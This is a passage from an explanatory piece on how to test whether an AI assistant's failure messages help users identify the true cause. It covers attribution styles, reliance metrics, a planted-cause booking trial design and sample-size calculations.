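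Adelka Niels, Monique Janneck and their colleagues use a much shorter form, with one question each for locus, stability, controllability and globality. In a laboratory study, they gave 58 people pairs of computer tasks, one easy and one hard or impossible. One impossible task was to find building regulations on a council website that didn't contain them. They then grouped people who had answered alike and found three styles of explaining failure. "Realistic" users saw a mixture of internal and external causes that would change. "Confident" users took the most responsibility for their failures but felt in control and expected to do better. "Resigned" users thought the causes were external, lasting and beyond their influence.

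So the users who blamed themselves most seemed to be coping best. A designer who only counted self-blame would worry about the confident users and overlook the resigned ones, who no longer expect anything they do to matter. A separate study by Niels and Janneck (2017) followed 109 people over time and found that those with favourable attribution styles were more motivated to solve problems.

The styles may not be natural groups, because the statistical method always sorts people into groups, whether or not natural ones exist. The groups also changed with the setting. A diary study produced a "shrugging" style, while usability tests and a survey of remembered failures produced a "stoical" one. Using the four scores directly is safer than sorting users into styles. The scores are most useful before a test begins, since a message might help resigned users and do nothing for confident ones. They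 are a poor measure of whether a message worked, because one message is unlikely to change a habit.

### Observing what users accept

A test of reliance has to count responses to both right and wrong outputs. If it included only good bookings, a user who accepts everything would get a perfect score, and so would a user who rejects everything if it included only bad ones.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) adds a step in which the user answers before seeing the AI's advice. The user then sees the advice and gives a final answer. If the user and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI, so those cases don't count. The table shows invented results for one user answering 20 questions.

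| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Name | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Under-reliance | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance | 1 |
| Same as the advice | Right or wrong | Either | Left out | 9 |

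Relative AI reliance is the share of useful corrections that the user accepted, here 3 out of 6 (50 per cent). Relative self-reliance is the share of misleading advice that the user resisted after starting with the right answer, here 4 out of 5 (80 per cent). A perfect user would score 100 per cent on both.

Schemmer and colleagues tried this with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised relative AI reliance from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, a borderline significant difference, and left relative self-reliance about the same (71.9 and 69.5 per cent). But in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples helped people accept good corrections but made them worse at resisting bad ones.

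A single combined score can hide such a trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, so there was no sign that explanations helped people tell wrong advice from right.

Researchers haven't settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used the measures by Schemmer and colleagues, while another ten counted how often users followed wrong advice or ignored right advice. Under the second method, a user who follows wrong advice is counted as over-relying even if they would have made the same mistake alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*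 (2024) argues that the usual definitions lack a statistical basis, and separates how often people follow advice from how well they can tell the cases apart.

For an assistant that runs errands, the simple count is often enough. Someone who wants a table on the 11th already knows the right date and only has to notice that the confirmation gives the 18th. The two-step method suits tasks where the user has to work something out, such as which of three quotes is cheapest, but it also changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that people cling to an answer they have already given, which may be why their participants accepted so few corrections.

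### What ratings leave out

Asking people how satisfied they are or how much they trust the assistant would be much easier, but a trust questionnaire would have missed the change in behaviour in the hotel experiment. Average trust there was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its good corrections and less likely to resist its bad advice, so a rise in trust could accompany better decisions, worse ones, or some of each.

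People also cannot report their own reliance very accurately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice. Those who used the underlying evidence gave lower ratings, so a low score may come from a careful user rather than a dissatisfied one.

Satisfaction ratings can also mislead when an explanation deals with blame. *The Influence of Computer-Related Attributions on System Evaluation in Usability Testing* (Niels and Janneck, 2017) found that people's ratings of a system were related to how they explained what happened when they used it. If users who blame themselves rate the software more favorably, a message that correctly tells them the assistant was at fault could lower satisfaction, and a maker that chose messages by satisfaction would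 reject the accurate one.

### A trial with a planted cause

In a fair test, the researchers know the true cause of each failure because they arranged it. The wrong-week booking is hard to stage, since many participants would type a date and avoid the failure. A restaurant whose name doesn't uniquely identify it works better. Each participant gets a card with the restaurant's name and a map, then asks the assistant for a table. Participants have to word the request themselves, because nobody would blame themselves for a request that a researcher dictated. Most will probably give only the restaurant's name.

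For half the participants, the town has two restaurants with that name and the assistant picks the wrong one. For the rest, the town has only one and the assistant attaches the wrong address. Both groups see a booking at the wrong address and, without an explanation, can only guess why. After the failure, the software selects one of three messages at random.

| True cause | No message | Apology only | Causal explanation |
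|---|---|---|---|
| The request fitted two restaurants | Only the wrong address | "Sorry about that." | "Two restaurants here have that name. I picked the one in Mill Street, and I should have asked which you meant." |
| The assistant made an error | Only the wrong address | "Sorry about that." | "Your request was clear. I matched the name to the wrong address." |

Participants then answer the open question. If the request was ambiguous, an answer counts as correct when it mentions the shared name, whether or not it adds that the assistant should have asked. If the assistant made an error, a correct answer names the assistant or its maker and doesn't blame the user. "I'm hopeless at this" counts as incorrect in both versions. Next, participants make six more bookings, one of which comes back with the wrong time, and the software records which bookings they approve. The longer questionnaires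 come last so that they can't influence those decisions.

The explanation succeeds if it produces more correct answers than the other two messages for both causes, without leading people to approve more wrong bookings. Both causes are required because a message that always attributed the failure to the assistant would do very well when the assistant was at fault but fail when the request was ambiguous.

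The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Suppose that 40 per cent of people blame themselves for the assistant's error when they get no message, and that the explanation should cut this to 25 per cent. With a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference that isn't there (which gives the 1.96 below) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (which gives the 0.84), the number needed in each group is:

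n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.325 × 0.675) + 0.84 × √(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75)]² / (0.40 − 0.25)²

The 0.325 is the average of the two shares. The terms in the square brackets are 1.298 and 0.549, and the square of their sum is 3.41. Dividing that by 0.0225 gives just under 152 people per group, or 912 across six groups. If the researchers compare the explanation with both the apology and no message, and halve the 5 per cent significance level for each comparison to limit false positives, they need about 185 people per group.

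The figures of 40 and 25 per cent are planning guesses, which a small pilot should check. Detecting a fall half as large, from 40 to 32.5 per cent, would take about 644 people per group. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average. A study of that size, split into six groups, would have little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting even the fall from 40 to 25 per cent.

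Showing that accepted errors haven't risen is also harder than it sounds. If 30 per cent of people in each of two groups of 152 approve the wrong booking, the 95 per cent margin on the difference is about 10 points either way, so the trial could not rule out a rise of nearly 10 points. The researchers should decide beforehand how large a rise they would tolerate, and plant more errors per person if they need a narrower margin. Afterwards, they should tell all participants what really went wrong, or some will leave the study blaming themselves.

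### How tests mislead

The most common shortcut is to ask people to imagine a failure. In a pilot for the work on attribution styles, several people said that the invented scenarios felt artificial and were hard to relate to. When a scenario has this problem, people report weak emotions that hardly vary with the cause they name. For comparison, the students who described their own computing problems rated their anxiety between 7 and 8 out of 10, helplessness between 5 and 6.5, guilt about 4.5 and shame about 3.6. If people who imagine a failure report almost no guilt or shame, the scenario hasn't reproduced the experience, and the message being tested may not be the reason they don't blame themselves.

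Observers know things that users don't. Readers of Carro and Lagnado's hacking stories, for example, could see which decisions the AI had made, but a user looking at a wrong address can't. To measure the effect of this difference, researchers can show recordings of the users' sessions to a second group and ask them the same questions they asked the users. Any gap between the two groups' answers is an error that researchers would not have detected if they had studied only observers.

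A single session can't show whether an effect lasts. If the difference between messages is large on the first booking afterwards but has shrunk by the sixth, the effect may be fading. Over several weeks, people who give up also disappear from the data, so the remaining users look more persistent and more satisfied than the original group. Researchers should therefore record who leaves and after which message.

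Participants may also be polite to the assistant, or to the people they assume built it. Politeness inflates ratings, and it can inflate self-blame too, since "It was probably me" is a courteous thing to say. Signs of politeness include kinder answers to the assistant's own questions than to an anonymous form, and high trust ratings from people who then check every booking. Randomly assigning participants to answer either the assistant or the form would measure the difference between their answers.

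Finally, the people whom assistants misunderstand most are often missing from the sample. In 20 of the 22 studies in the review, the participants were ordinary members of the public or paid online workers with no special knowledge of the task, and the work on attribution styles drew mostly on well-educated people with ten years or more of computer experience. If hardly anyone in a sample reports repeated failures or rates the cause as lasting, the sample may have this gap. Adding a few people from a neglected group isn't enough. If a tenth of each group of 152 speak with an accent that the assistant handles badly, that is 15 people, and a self-blame rate of 40 per cent among them has a margin of error of about 25 points either way. Self-blame could rise among these speakers even as it fell overall, and the trial would not detect the rise. To learn whether a message helps them, researchers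 have to recruit enough of them for a separate full trial.
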